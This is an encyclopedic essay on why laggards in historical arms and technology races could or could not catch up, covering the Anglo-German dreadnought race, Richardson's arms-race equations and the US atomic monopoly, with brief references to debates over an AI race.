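# Historical technology and arms races in which the side behind could not catch up

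## What counts as a race, and as a gap that cannot be closed?

In a technology race or an arms race, rival states or companies each try to get ahead of the other in weapons, machines or know-how. Sometimes the side that started behind catches up, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. In other races the leader stays ahead until the rival stops trying, as Germany in effect did against the British navy shortly before the First World War. Historians, political scientists and economists have long tried to explain why some leads last and others don't, and people now cite past races when arguing about whether a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) would last.

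In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington uses "race" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions that have conflicting aims or fear each other. Each side must base its own target on the other's forces. Huntington therefore excludes the US naval expansion of the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently was not a response to any other country's programme.

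Other scholars add a threshold. Under Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, an arms race requires military spending on both sides to grow abnormally fast, at more than 10% a year compared with the usual 4 or 5%. Paul Scharre applied this definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that military AI did not qualify, since the Pentagon's identifiable AI research came to about 0.7% of its budget in 2020. That figure is old, and a test based on defence budgets would miss a contest between private companies. The looser idea of a technology race, which EA Forum's *Technology race* describes as rival teams competing to develop a powerful technology first, fits such contests better.

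The leader in a race is the side ahead on a given measure at a given date, and the laggard is the side behind. Both the measure and the date matter because a country can lead on one measure while trailing on another, and the two sides can swap places within a few years.

### Building more and inventing first

A quantitative race is a competition to build more of a known weapon or product. France and Germany competed this way over the size of their armies before 1914. Germany added 25,000 men in 1880, citing reforms abroad, France widened conscription in 1889, and Germany added another 20,000 men the next year. A qualitative race is a competition to be first with, or best at, a new technology, such as the atomic bomb. Most races combine the two. The side with fewer of the old weapon has a particular reason to introduce a new one, because doing so makes its rival's existing stock less valuable.

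Huntington thought a state that had fallen behind had a better chance of catching up in a qualitative race than in a quantitative one. He compared a quantitative race to a marathon decided by resources and determination, in which a state that has fallen well behind will hardly ever recover. He compared a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line, and thought a lead in quality is always lost eventually.

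His own best case, the French challenge to the British navy, supports only half of this. For about a century the French fleet had been roughly two-thirds as strong as the British. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line, the largest wooden warships, and France had 45. France then turned to steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam-driven ships of the line. Three years later Britain was ahead again, by 53 to 35. By then France had moved on to ironclads, warships with iron armour, and in May 1861 it had fifteen built or under construction to Britain's seven. By 1866 Britain led by nineteen to thirteen, close to the old two-thirds ratio. Steam and iron armour each gave France a fresh start, but Britain regained its lead both times because it had the larger industry, the advantage that decides a long race.

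The claim that a lead in quality never lasts was also easier to make in 1958. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson name two qualitative leads that have held for decades: stealth aircraft, and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on computer chips. They attribute these leads to industrial capacity, huge capital costs and tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced people and organisations hold and that documents do not convey. So knowing that a race is qualitative is not enough to tell whether the side behind can catch up.

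Races also differ in whether they have a finish line. The race to the Moon had one, and once the United States had landed people there in July 1969, the Soviet Union could no longer be first. The race for the atomic bomb had a weaker one, since a state either has a bomb or doesn't, but the country that comes second still gets a bomb. Races to build better battleships, fighter aircraft and microchips have no finish line, so the leader is only ahead for the time being.

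### Three ways to measure a gap

In *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (1987), the economist Pavle Sicherl set out three measures of a gap. The absolute difference is the leader's level minus the laggard's. The ratio is the leader's level divided by the laggard's. The time lag is the time between the leader reaching a level and the laggard reaching it. In one of Sicherl's examples, men's average wage in 1976 was 37% above women's. As a time lag, the same gap was seven years, because men's average wage had reached the women's 1976 level in 1969.

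The three can move in different directions. Suppose two firms both double their output every year, and one is a year behind.

| Year | Leader | Laggard | Absolute difference | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 year |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 year |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 year |

Anyone who plots the absolute difference sees a leader running away. By the ratio and the lag, nothing has changed in three years.

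In Sicherl's formula for steady exponential growth, the lag equals the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by the yearly growth rate. If output doubles every year, the growth rate is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a ratio of 2 is a lag of one year. If output doubles every six months, the growth rate is twice as high, and a one-year lag means a ratio of 4.

The ratio rises to 4 only if the laggard keeps following the leader's path a year behind, and so speeds up a year later. If both firms speed up on the same day, perhaps because both buy the same better machine, the ratio stays at 2 and the lag shrinks to six months. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumes that the lag stays constant. He argues that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead will be equivalent to a lead of 30 to 300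 years then. His argument requires that leaks and spying not speed up along with the research. Kokotajlo expects that they will not, because the people and institutions involved will still be human, but he does not claim much confidence.

A lag also understates the laggard's task, because the leader keeps growing. The time needed to catch up is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's size to the laggard's, divided by the difference between their growth rates. A laggard that grows no faster than the leader never catches up. If the leader is twice as large and grows at 5% a year while the laggard grows at 8%, the laggard reaches the leader's present level in just under nine years but catches up only after 23.

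Which measure to use depends on the purpose. An admiral who expects a battle next month needs to know how many ships each side has, while a firm deciding whether to enter a market may care more about how many years of work it has to make up. Counts can also be wrong. Huntington notes that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, and the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that so many statistics are available that people can select some to support almost any story about who is ahead.

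### When has a laggard failed?

A side can reasonably be said to have been unable to close a gap, and not just to have been behind, if it tried to catch up, had enough time for the effort to work, and was still behind when the difference mattered or when it stopped trying.

The condition about trying matters because a race needs at least two competitors who want to win, according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), so a country that never entered did not lose. The condition about time prevents premature judgments. In 1947, for example, an observer could have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was unable to build an atomic bomb. Huntington lists three ways an arms race can end: war, an agreement, or one side giving up. France meets the test for failure because it gave up while behind in the mid-1860s. It had challenged the British navy on and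 off for 25 years and had drawn level twice. The naval race between Argentina and Chile, which strained both countries' finances, can't be classified either way because they agreed to limit their fleets by treaty in 1902.

A side's clear failure to catch up does not prove that catching up was impossible, since a better policy might have worked. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 study by Tobias Sytsma for the American research institute RAND, uses a stricter idea. It separates a temporary head start from a situation in which capability, use and investment reinforce one another, so that the gap widens and the follower loses its means of contesting it. Establishing that a gap was of the second kind requires evidence that this mechanism was at work, which a list of sides that failed to catch up does not provide.

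Saying that a gap had closed, held steady or widened by a given date means little without a stated measure. In the table above, the gap held steady by two measures and widened by the third.

The well-known races are not a random sample, so counting how often each outcome occurred among them would be misleading. Huntington worked from thirteen races, starting in 1840, and conceded that his choice might seem arbitrary. Races that ended in a war or a spectacular weapon are remembered much better than those in which the side behind caught up quietly or dropped out early. For example, Huntington quotes a British military historian on the few years in which France overtook Britain at sea, a reversal "almost entirely unknown in either country to-day". People forgot it because no war broke out while it lasted.

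### Why states fear falling behind

States often race without any wish to attack, because the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Robert Jervis explained this problem, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which became the standard account. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few such harmless measures. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies.

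Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows how one side in a race reasoned about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if only it built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it did not list the option of neither side building.

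Jervis thought the strongest driver of a race was the harm a state would suffer if it held back and the other side did not. A state that can survive a setback can wait and see. American officials disagreed about the same possible gap when they argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough margin even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters foresaw catastrophe.

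Scharre, drawing on the political scientist Charles Glaser, also notes a gap in the argument. It is not obvious why making a rival less secure should be bad for the state that does it, since it may deter the rival. The harm comes when the rival arms in response and both states end up poorer or facing a more dangerous kind of war.

The extreme case of this fear is what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from an online reading group on the book, a participant defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The standard is relative. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that being able to destroy the world is not enough to dominate it.

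It is debatable whether anyone has ever had such an advantage. One reader in Grace's group proposed the American atomic monopoly just after 1945. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that a few bombs would not have defeated it. That reply seems to me easy to dismiss only if one assumes a large and growing stock of bombs, which the United States did not have in the first year.

 

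The reply is convincing for 1945, when the Americans had only a few bombs, but less convincing for a later year in which they had more.

The two ideas reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues expect that if states believe the first to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could dominate the rest, that belief will set off an intense security dilemma even if it is false.

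### The objection that most technologies are not races

Many writers doubt that technological competition should be called a race at all. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity, cars or computers. He argues that some inventors and firms grew rich, but the balance of power stayed roughly the same, and every developed country now has all three. He suggests that people remember the race for nuclear weapons because the technology is binary. A country without the best stealth bomber can still fly somewhat less stealthy planes, but nobody can build a slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city.

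Arbel and Tokson add that knowledge leaks. When a leader shows that something can be done, rivals learn where to put their effort, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson also worry that talk of a race can create the security dilemma it is meant to describe.

Both pieces allow for one possible exception, an AI that improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes an overwhelming one. Alexander doubts this will happen, and Arbel and Tokson expect hardware and electricity to slow the self-improvement. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) treats it as the main case in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argues that a country can keep the military balance if it falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles, but not if it falls behind in superintelligence.

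The objection is a better argument against the idea of a finish line than against the idea that being behind matters. Every developed country now has electricity, but this is partly because a country without it would not be called developed, so the example counts only countries that caught up. Industrialisation had no finish line either. According to figures Scharre cites, China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output in 1790, and India and Europe had about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land, though conquest probably caused part of the fall in China's and India's shares as well as following from it.

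## Why could Germany not match the Royal Navy before 1914?

By 1914 Germany had about as much industrial output as Britain and made more than twice as much steel. Yet after sixteen years of building battleships, its fleet was still much smaller. Germany struggled mainly to pay for the ships, because its central government had weak powers to tax and also had to support a large army.

### From the Navy Laws to HMS *Dreadnought*

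In 1898 Britain had 39 first-rate capital ships, the large armoured warships meant to decide sea battles, and Germany had 8, according to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023). That year the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed a Navy Law that began a big building programme, and in 1900 it passed a second law for a larger one. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, planned both. He wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, large enough to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. He also meant the fleet to pressure Britain in peacetime into accepting Germany as an equal world power, as Bönker explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

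Tirpitz expected Britain to run out of money and sailors first. According to *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (Seligmann, 2016), Britain would have needed at least 90 battleships to be certain of beating a German fleet of 60, and Tirpitz thought it could neither pay for nor crew that many. On this reasoning, Germany had the cheaper task though it was behind, because Britain had to build three ships for every two German ones.

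In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns and could reach 21 knots, faster than any other battleship. Cartwright's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* says it took just twelve months to build. The new ship made older battleships on both sides far less valuable, and people came to call battleships of the new kind dreadnoughts.

The dreadnought made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had the most of them. This gave Germany a fresh start, as steam and iron armour had once given France, although this time the leading naval power introduced the new technology. Britain gained briefly from being first, but from 1906 to 1915, by Skold's count, it had on average only 1.7 first-rate capital ships for each German one, compared with nearly five in 1898.

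Germany could copy the design, which was easier with battleships than with many later weapons, but it also had to pay to enlarge the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea, which was too small for the ships. In *England and the German Fleet*, a chapter of his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) recalled having to ask the Reichstag for the money. He believed the British had counted on the canal to keep Germany from following them.

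### The race at its height

The German Navy Law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. The 1908 law shortened the time a ship stayed in service, so Germany would replace its old battleships with dreadnoughts sooner, and the British were now counting dreadnoughts. Tirpitz's later claim that the law had not added a single ship to the planned fleet was therefore true only in a narrow sense.

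British officials also suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster than its laws allowed. Part of the evidence was an early contract for one battleship, which a Danzig shipyard had requested to avoid laying off workers. These suspicions led to the "Navy Scare" of 1909. The Liberal cabinet was divided because several ministers wanted the money for social reform. The Conservatives and much of the press demanded eight new dreadnoughts. The government compromised on four at once and four more if necessary, and eventually ordered all eight.

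In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco during a dispute with France, and had to back down when Britain supported the French. Tirpitz used the humiliation to ask for another Navy Law. In February 1912, while the German government was still considering it, the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek an agreement. Germany offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. The British refused because they would have given up their freedom to help France in return for a superiority they already had.

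Bönker thinks the talks could not have succeeded. Tirpitz could block any agreement he disliked, and the British government mainly wanted to keep its lead at a lower cost. The new law passed with two extra ships instead of the three Tirpitz had requested. By then the German government was giving priority to the army, and Skold judges that Britain had won the race by 1912.

When war began in August 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26, according to Bönker. Both figures include battle cruisers, which carried similar guns but gave up armour for speed. Germany would have needed 30 to reach two-thirds of the British total.

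Skold's count gives Britain a narrower lead in 1914, 1.48 to 1, which is just inside the ratio Tirpitz had wanted. By this count, Britain also fell short of its own target, which the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4* gives as a fleet at least 160% of the size of Germany's. The two counts probably differ because Britain had more ships still under construction.

Even this ratio did not have the effect Tirpitz had hoped for. Britain went to war anyway and blockaded Germany from a distance, and the German fleet spent most of the war in port. Germany had narrowed the gap a great deal over fourteen years, but had then turned to other priorities while still behind.

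### Why Britain could answer every increase

British naval spending rose 69%, from £31.3 million in 1907–08 to £52.8 million in 1913–14. German spending had grown faster at first, from a much lower level. *Great Britain and Germany*, a 1909 article, puts average German spending at £4.6 million a year in 1889–98 and £10.9 million in 1899–1908.

For the following years, the table compares Britain's spending on its navy alone with Germany's spending on its army and navy together. The British figures, from the Churchill Archives Centre, cover financial years. The German figures come from the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*.

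| Year | British navy (£ million) | German army and navy (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 35.7 | 63.1 |
| 1910 | 40.4 | 62.0 |
| 1911 | 44.4 | 62.5 |
| 1912 | 45.1 | 68.2 |
| 1913 | 52.8 | 95.4 |

Between 1909 and 1911 Britain added almost £9 million to its yearly naval spending, while Germany's whole defence budget did not grow. When the German budget finally rose sharply in 1913, most of the increase went to the army.

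Britain could spend more than Germany because its government could raise taxes. The People's Budget of 1909 raised new revenue, mainly from the wealthy, to pay for both dreadnoughts and social reform. The House of Lords rejected it, setting off a constitutional crisis and an election, but it became law in April 1910. Bönker sees the budget as a signal that Britain could find whatever money it needed to stay ahead.

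Britain also had the larger shipbuilding industry. By August 1914 the Royal Navy had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships, not counting battle cruisers. During the same years it built up its small attack craft. Skold finds that Britain and Germany had almost the same number of torpedo boats and similar vessels in the mid-1890s, but that Britain had twice as many on average from 1899 to 1915.

Seligmann argues that Tirpitz had wanted a race in numbers alone and that the British made it a race in quality as well. They kept making their battleships bigger, faster and better armed, and each improvement raised the cost of competing. HMS *Dreadnought* cost £1.85 million, while HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, which Britain planned in 1912, cost £4 million, according to the Churchill Archives Centre. The rising cost hurt Germany's poorer treasury more than Britain's. British ships were not better in every way,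 though, and thin armour was one reason Britain lost several battle cruisers at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

Britain was an island, so it did not need an army as large as those of the continental powers. Germany had just over 750,000 soldiers in 1912, by Cartwright's figures, while Britain planned to send a force of 150,000 to France if war came.

Diplomacy also helped Britain. Tirpitz had assumed that Britain would have to keep its fleet scattered around the world to guard against France and Russia. But Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Between those two settlements, Japan destroyed most of the Russian navy. Britain could then bring its best ships home and leave much of the Mediterranean to the French. Seligmann notes that by 1914 all of Britain's dreadnought battleships faced Germany across the North Sea.

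Germany's fleet was partly responsible for this. Skold accepts the view that the naval challenge was a central part of the hostility surrounding Britain's agreement with France. If that is right, Tirpitz's ships helped free more British ships to oppose them, as in a security dilemma.

### What held Germany back

The German Empire was a federation of 25 states, which kept the income tax for themselves. The central government relied mainly on tariffs and on taxes on goods such as sugar, beer and tobacco. Direct taxes supplied only 14% of its revenue, according to Gross's *War Finance (Germany)* (2014). Paying for warships therefore meant either making food and drink more expensive, which the Social Democrats fought, or taxing income and property, which the states resisted.

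*The agony of central power* (Hefeker, 2001) describes how the states limited the central government's finances. They held a veto over fiscal laws through the federal council. From 1879, the Franckenstein clause also required the central government to give them any tariff and tobacco tax revenue above a fixed sum, initially 130 million marks. The states in turn contributed to the central budget, but parliament had a say in how much of that money the government could use. Even small increases in consumption taxes took years to pass.

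The constitution allowed borrowing for "extraordinary" expenses without defining them, so the government borrowed, and the fleet was one of the main reasons. Investors noticed the borrowing, and Germany had to pay more interest on its bonds than Britain or France and, after 1900, more than even Italy. Gross writes that Adolf Wermuth, the finance minister, feared that the country's "financial armament" did not match its "military armament".

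In 1909 both governments asked for new taxes. Britain's People's Budget eventually passed, but the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, could not get the taxes he wanted through the Reichstag and resigned in July.

The army had a strong claim on the available money because Germany had France on one side and Russia on the other, and a bigger fleet would be little help against either. As the race went on, a growing number of critics inside and outside the government pointed to Britain's greater financial strength. They also argued that the fleet was making enemies and that the army should come first again. Tirpitz replied that Germany had already invested too much to stop.

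Germany was probably rich enough to build more ships, so the limit before 1914 was mostly political. Cartwright cites estimates that Germany spent 3.5% of its national output on arms in 1914 and Britain 4.9%. At the British share, Germany would have spent very roughly £38 million a year more, equal to nearly three-quarters of the British naval budget. During the war, the German public lent its government far larger sums. A government able to tax incomes could have come much closer to matching the Royal Navy, although Britain might then have raised its own taxes further.

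### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, began trying to describe the causes of war mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of an arms race has two equations, in which x and y are the two sides' levels of arms:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand terms are the rates at which each side's arms grow. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how heavily its own arms burden it. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which can lead a side to arm even if the other has no weapons.

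Arms stop growing when both rates are zero. Solving the equations for that case gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

Suppose two sides react equally strongly (k = l = 0.5) and have equal grievances (g = h = 1), but the first bears the burden of arms more easily (a = 0.6 against b = 1). Then ab − kl is 0.35, x settles at 1.5/0.35, or about 4.3, and y settles at 1.1/0.35, or about 3.1. The first side stays ahead permanently, though it is no more frightened or ambitious than the second. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for Britain and Germany.

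Greater determination would help the second side less than one might expect, because the first side would also arm further in response. If the second side's grievance doubles to h = 2, its arms rise to about 4.9, but the first side's rise to 5.7. The second side draws level only at h = 5, when both sides have arms of 10, more than three times what the second side had at the start. Similarly, Tirpitz's larger programmes narrowed the gap with Britain but led Britain to build more.

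The two sides settle at these levels only if ab is greater than kl. Suppose the first side adds one unit of arms. The second eventually adds l/b units in response, and the first then adds k/a units for each of those. Each round of reactions is therefore kl/ab times as large as the one before. In the example this ratio is about 0.42, so the reactions die away. If k and l were both 0.8, the ratio would be about 1.07, and both sides would go on arming without limit.

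Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four budgets together rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He did not include Britain, so he was not testing the model on the naval race, although accounts of it sometimes give that impression.

To fit them he made two simplifications, assuming that both alliances reacted equally strongly (k = l) and bore the burden equally well (a = b). Adding the equations together then gives

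d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

If this is right, a plot of the yearly increase in total spending against the total should be a straight line. Richardson's points lay very close to one, with a slope of about 0.73 a year. A positive slope means that k is greater than a, so the race was unstable. The line reached zero growth at a total of about £195 million. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938), Richardson redefined x as threats minus co-operation such as trade, and he took the £195 million as the defence spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset. Spending in 1909 was already slightly above that amount.

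The fit is less impressive than it looks, because five years of budgets give only four points and a straight line has two adjustable numbers. Assuming a = b also removes the difference that kept one side ahead in the example above. Subtracting one equation from the other then shows that the gap between the two sides must move steadily towards a fixed value, (g − h)/(k + a), which is zero if their grievances are equal. In Richardson's data, however, the gap widened from £31 million in 1909 to £51 million in 1912, then fell to £44 million in 1913. His test therefore supports, at most, the idea of a spiral, and does not explain why a leader stays ahead.

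The data may not support a spiral in which each side arms in response to the other. Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975), in *Complete Solution to Richardson's Arms Race Equations*, found that a simpler model, in which each side's arms growth drives its own further growth, could also explain them. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, treats this as a general problem. Spending can grow exponentially because two rivals are reacting to each other, because arms manufacturers and officials at home keep pressing for more, or because both countries fear a third.

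Smith also complains that the terms are vague. The number a might equally measure the burden of arms or how slowly a bureaucracy moves. Later researchers found little evidence that any such equations hold steady over time. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both tested nuclear weapons. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", whereas the British cabinet of 1909 argued for months about the cost.

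### Was Britain racing against Germany at all?

Richardson's model assumes that each side reacts to the other, but some historians doubt that Britain was reacting to Germany. The American historian Arthur Marder set out the older view in books published in 1940 and 1961, which presented the German threat as the reason for British naval reform. *Sir John Fisher's Naval Revolution* (Lambert, 2002), based on a large study of the archives, challenged this view, as did the historian Jon Sumida. In their account, the Admiralty worried at least as much about France and Russia as about Germany, because French and Russian fast cruisers could attack British trade around the world. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, supposedly wanted to stop building battleships and instead defend Britain with torpedo craft and the empire with battle cruisers.

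Epstein's *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry* defends Lambert and Sumida on the grounds that their evidence is better than Marder's. Marder did his key research at the Admiralty in four weeks in 1938, without free access to the records, and had to keep his citations vague. Lambert and Sumida read far more records, including papers on finance and trade.

Their critics reply that they rely too much on what Fisher may have intended. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen, in *Evolution or Revolution*, complain that proponents of the argument treat many surviving documents as smokescreens and then guess at the contents of missing ones. These critics prefer to judge the navy by what it did, which was to build battleships and station them in the North Sea. Seligmann adds that it is hard to see what threat Russia posed once Japan had sunk its fleet.

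Much of the disagreement is about dates. Epstein accepts that the Admiralty saw Germany as an emerging threat, and Bönker, who takes the German challenge seriously, agrees that other worries shaped British building until after 1906. The doubters have a good case for those early years but a much weaker one for 1909, when cabinet, parliament and the press were arguing about how many dreadnoughts Germany would have. By Huntington's definition, which requires each side to base its target on the other's forces, the race may have lasted only from about 1908 to 1912. Germany had been chasing Britain for a decade by then, and for most of that time the British had stayed far ahead with a fleet meant largely for other enemies.

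## Why did the American lead in atomic bombs last only four years?

In August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The monopoly was short because Soviet physicists were already capable of building a bomb, spies had told them a great deal about the American design, and Stalin gave them whatever else they needed after Hiroshima. The United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union well into the 1960s.

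### The Manhattan Project

An atomic bomb explodes through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atomic nuclei and each split releases more neutrons. Its designers could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium is easier to separate, but it has to come from a nuclear reactor. A plutonium bomb also needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal extremely fast.

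The Manhattan Project, the American programme of 1942–45, followed both routes at once. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the cost of the whole American effort at $1.83 billion. At its peak in 1944, the effort employed about 125,000 people and took 0.4% of national output. About two-thirds of the money went on building plants and only 8% on scientific work.

The United States had not led from the start. In July 1941 British scientists concluded in the MAUD report that a bomb was feasible. They sent a copy to Washington, where the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. The British also expected a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year to cost only $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more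 than 40 times that.

### Why Germany and Japan built no bomb

Germany's war office started a secret nuclear project in the spring of 1939, more than three years before the Manhattan Project began. Its physicists then made mistakes that set them back. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a substance such as graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. The Germans rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also arranged most of their uranium in layers and did not try a lattice, which works better, until February 1945. They never achieved a sustained chain reaction.

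Other countries made similar mistakes but had ways of discovering them. The Americans corrected the British, who had also misjudged graphite. For two years the Americans overlooked the kind of chain reaction that a uranium bomb needs, until the British pointed it out. Soviet physicists thought a reactor would not run on natural uranium, but learned otherwise from spies. Germany had no ally who could correct it, and its spies seem to have found out little.

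These mistakes would have mattered more if Germany had been trying hard to build a bomb. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* reports that the project's leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, told military officials in June 1942 that he was sceptical about a bomb. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. The essay *Are you really in a race?* adds that Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that arms factories needed the labour and raw materials. Heisenberg also could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

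Germany therefore does not count as a laggard that tried and failed. A uranium bomb was probably beyond its means, but it might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a large, coordinated project by mid-1940. Japan had only about 100 researchers on its project and was short of uranium.

Many of the scientists who built the American bomb believed that they were racing Hitler. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it difficult to imagine the United States investing so much without credible reports of a German project. But according to DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?*, the German weapons programme was already dead by the time the Manhattan Project was running.

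*Are you really in a race?* treats the race against Germany as a mistake that may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was reasonable in 1941, because a German chemist had discovered fission and Germany had started work early. It was much less reasonable after November 1944, when American agents in Strasbourg seized papers showing how little the Germans had done, but the Manhattan Project carried on. Ord is puzzled that the Allies had made so little effort to spy on the German programme before then, given the trouble they took to sabotage the heavy water plant.

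### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union had a strong community of physicists before the war. According to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had worked out by 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The German invasion then stopped most of the work. A spy in London sent Moscow the findings of the MAUD report in autumn 1941, but the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge. In early 1945 the project still had at most about 1,000 people.

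On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and he later told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Before Hiroshima, any government that paid for a bomb project risked getting nothing for its money. Ord compares this to an auction in which the losers also have to pay. Once the Americans had shown that a bomb worked, a rival knew that it would get one if it spent enough.

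The Soviet effort was enormous for a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, nearly five times the American peak, though about half were mining or prospecting for uranium. Many of the miners in Central Asia were prisoners, and very few ever went free, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

The Soviet government's main worry at first was uranium. The United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. Khariton had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in Soviet-occupied Germany.

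American intelligence relied too heavily on the Soviet shortage of uranium ore. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that predictions in 1945 ranged from two years to never. The CIA settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and repeated that estimate five days before the first Soviet test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that the agency had contrary evidence. In 1947 an informant at a German chemical works reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts preferred pre-war geological surveys, which showed too little ore for such a programme. But those surveys were made before anyone had a strong reason to look for uranium, and the Soviets were willing to use ore containing as little as 1 or 2%.

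### How much time did the spies save?

Soviet spies delivered about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate that Ord cites. In 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who went to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, later explained why a plutonium bomb needed implosion. Plutonium nuclei sometimes split by themselves, so a bomb that brings the metal together too slowly will fizzle. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test for this. In 1945 Fuchs also supplied a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, which Kurchatov and Khariton decided to copy because they were under pressure to work quickly.

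Historians can only estimate how much time spying saved the Soviets. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's view as months or even years, and Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets heard about plutonium in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait until August 1945, when the American government published the Smyth Report. The report described reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. The list of known spies may also be incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) describes an engineer at Los Alamos whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

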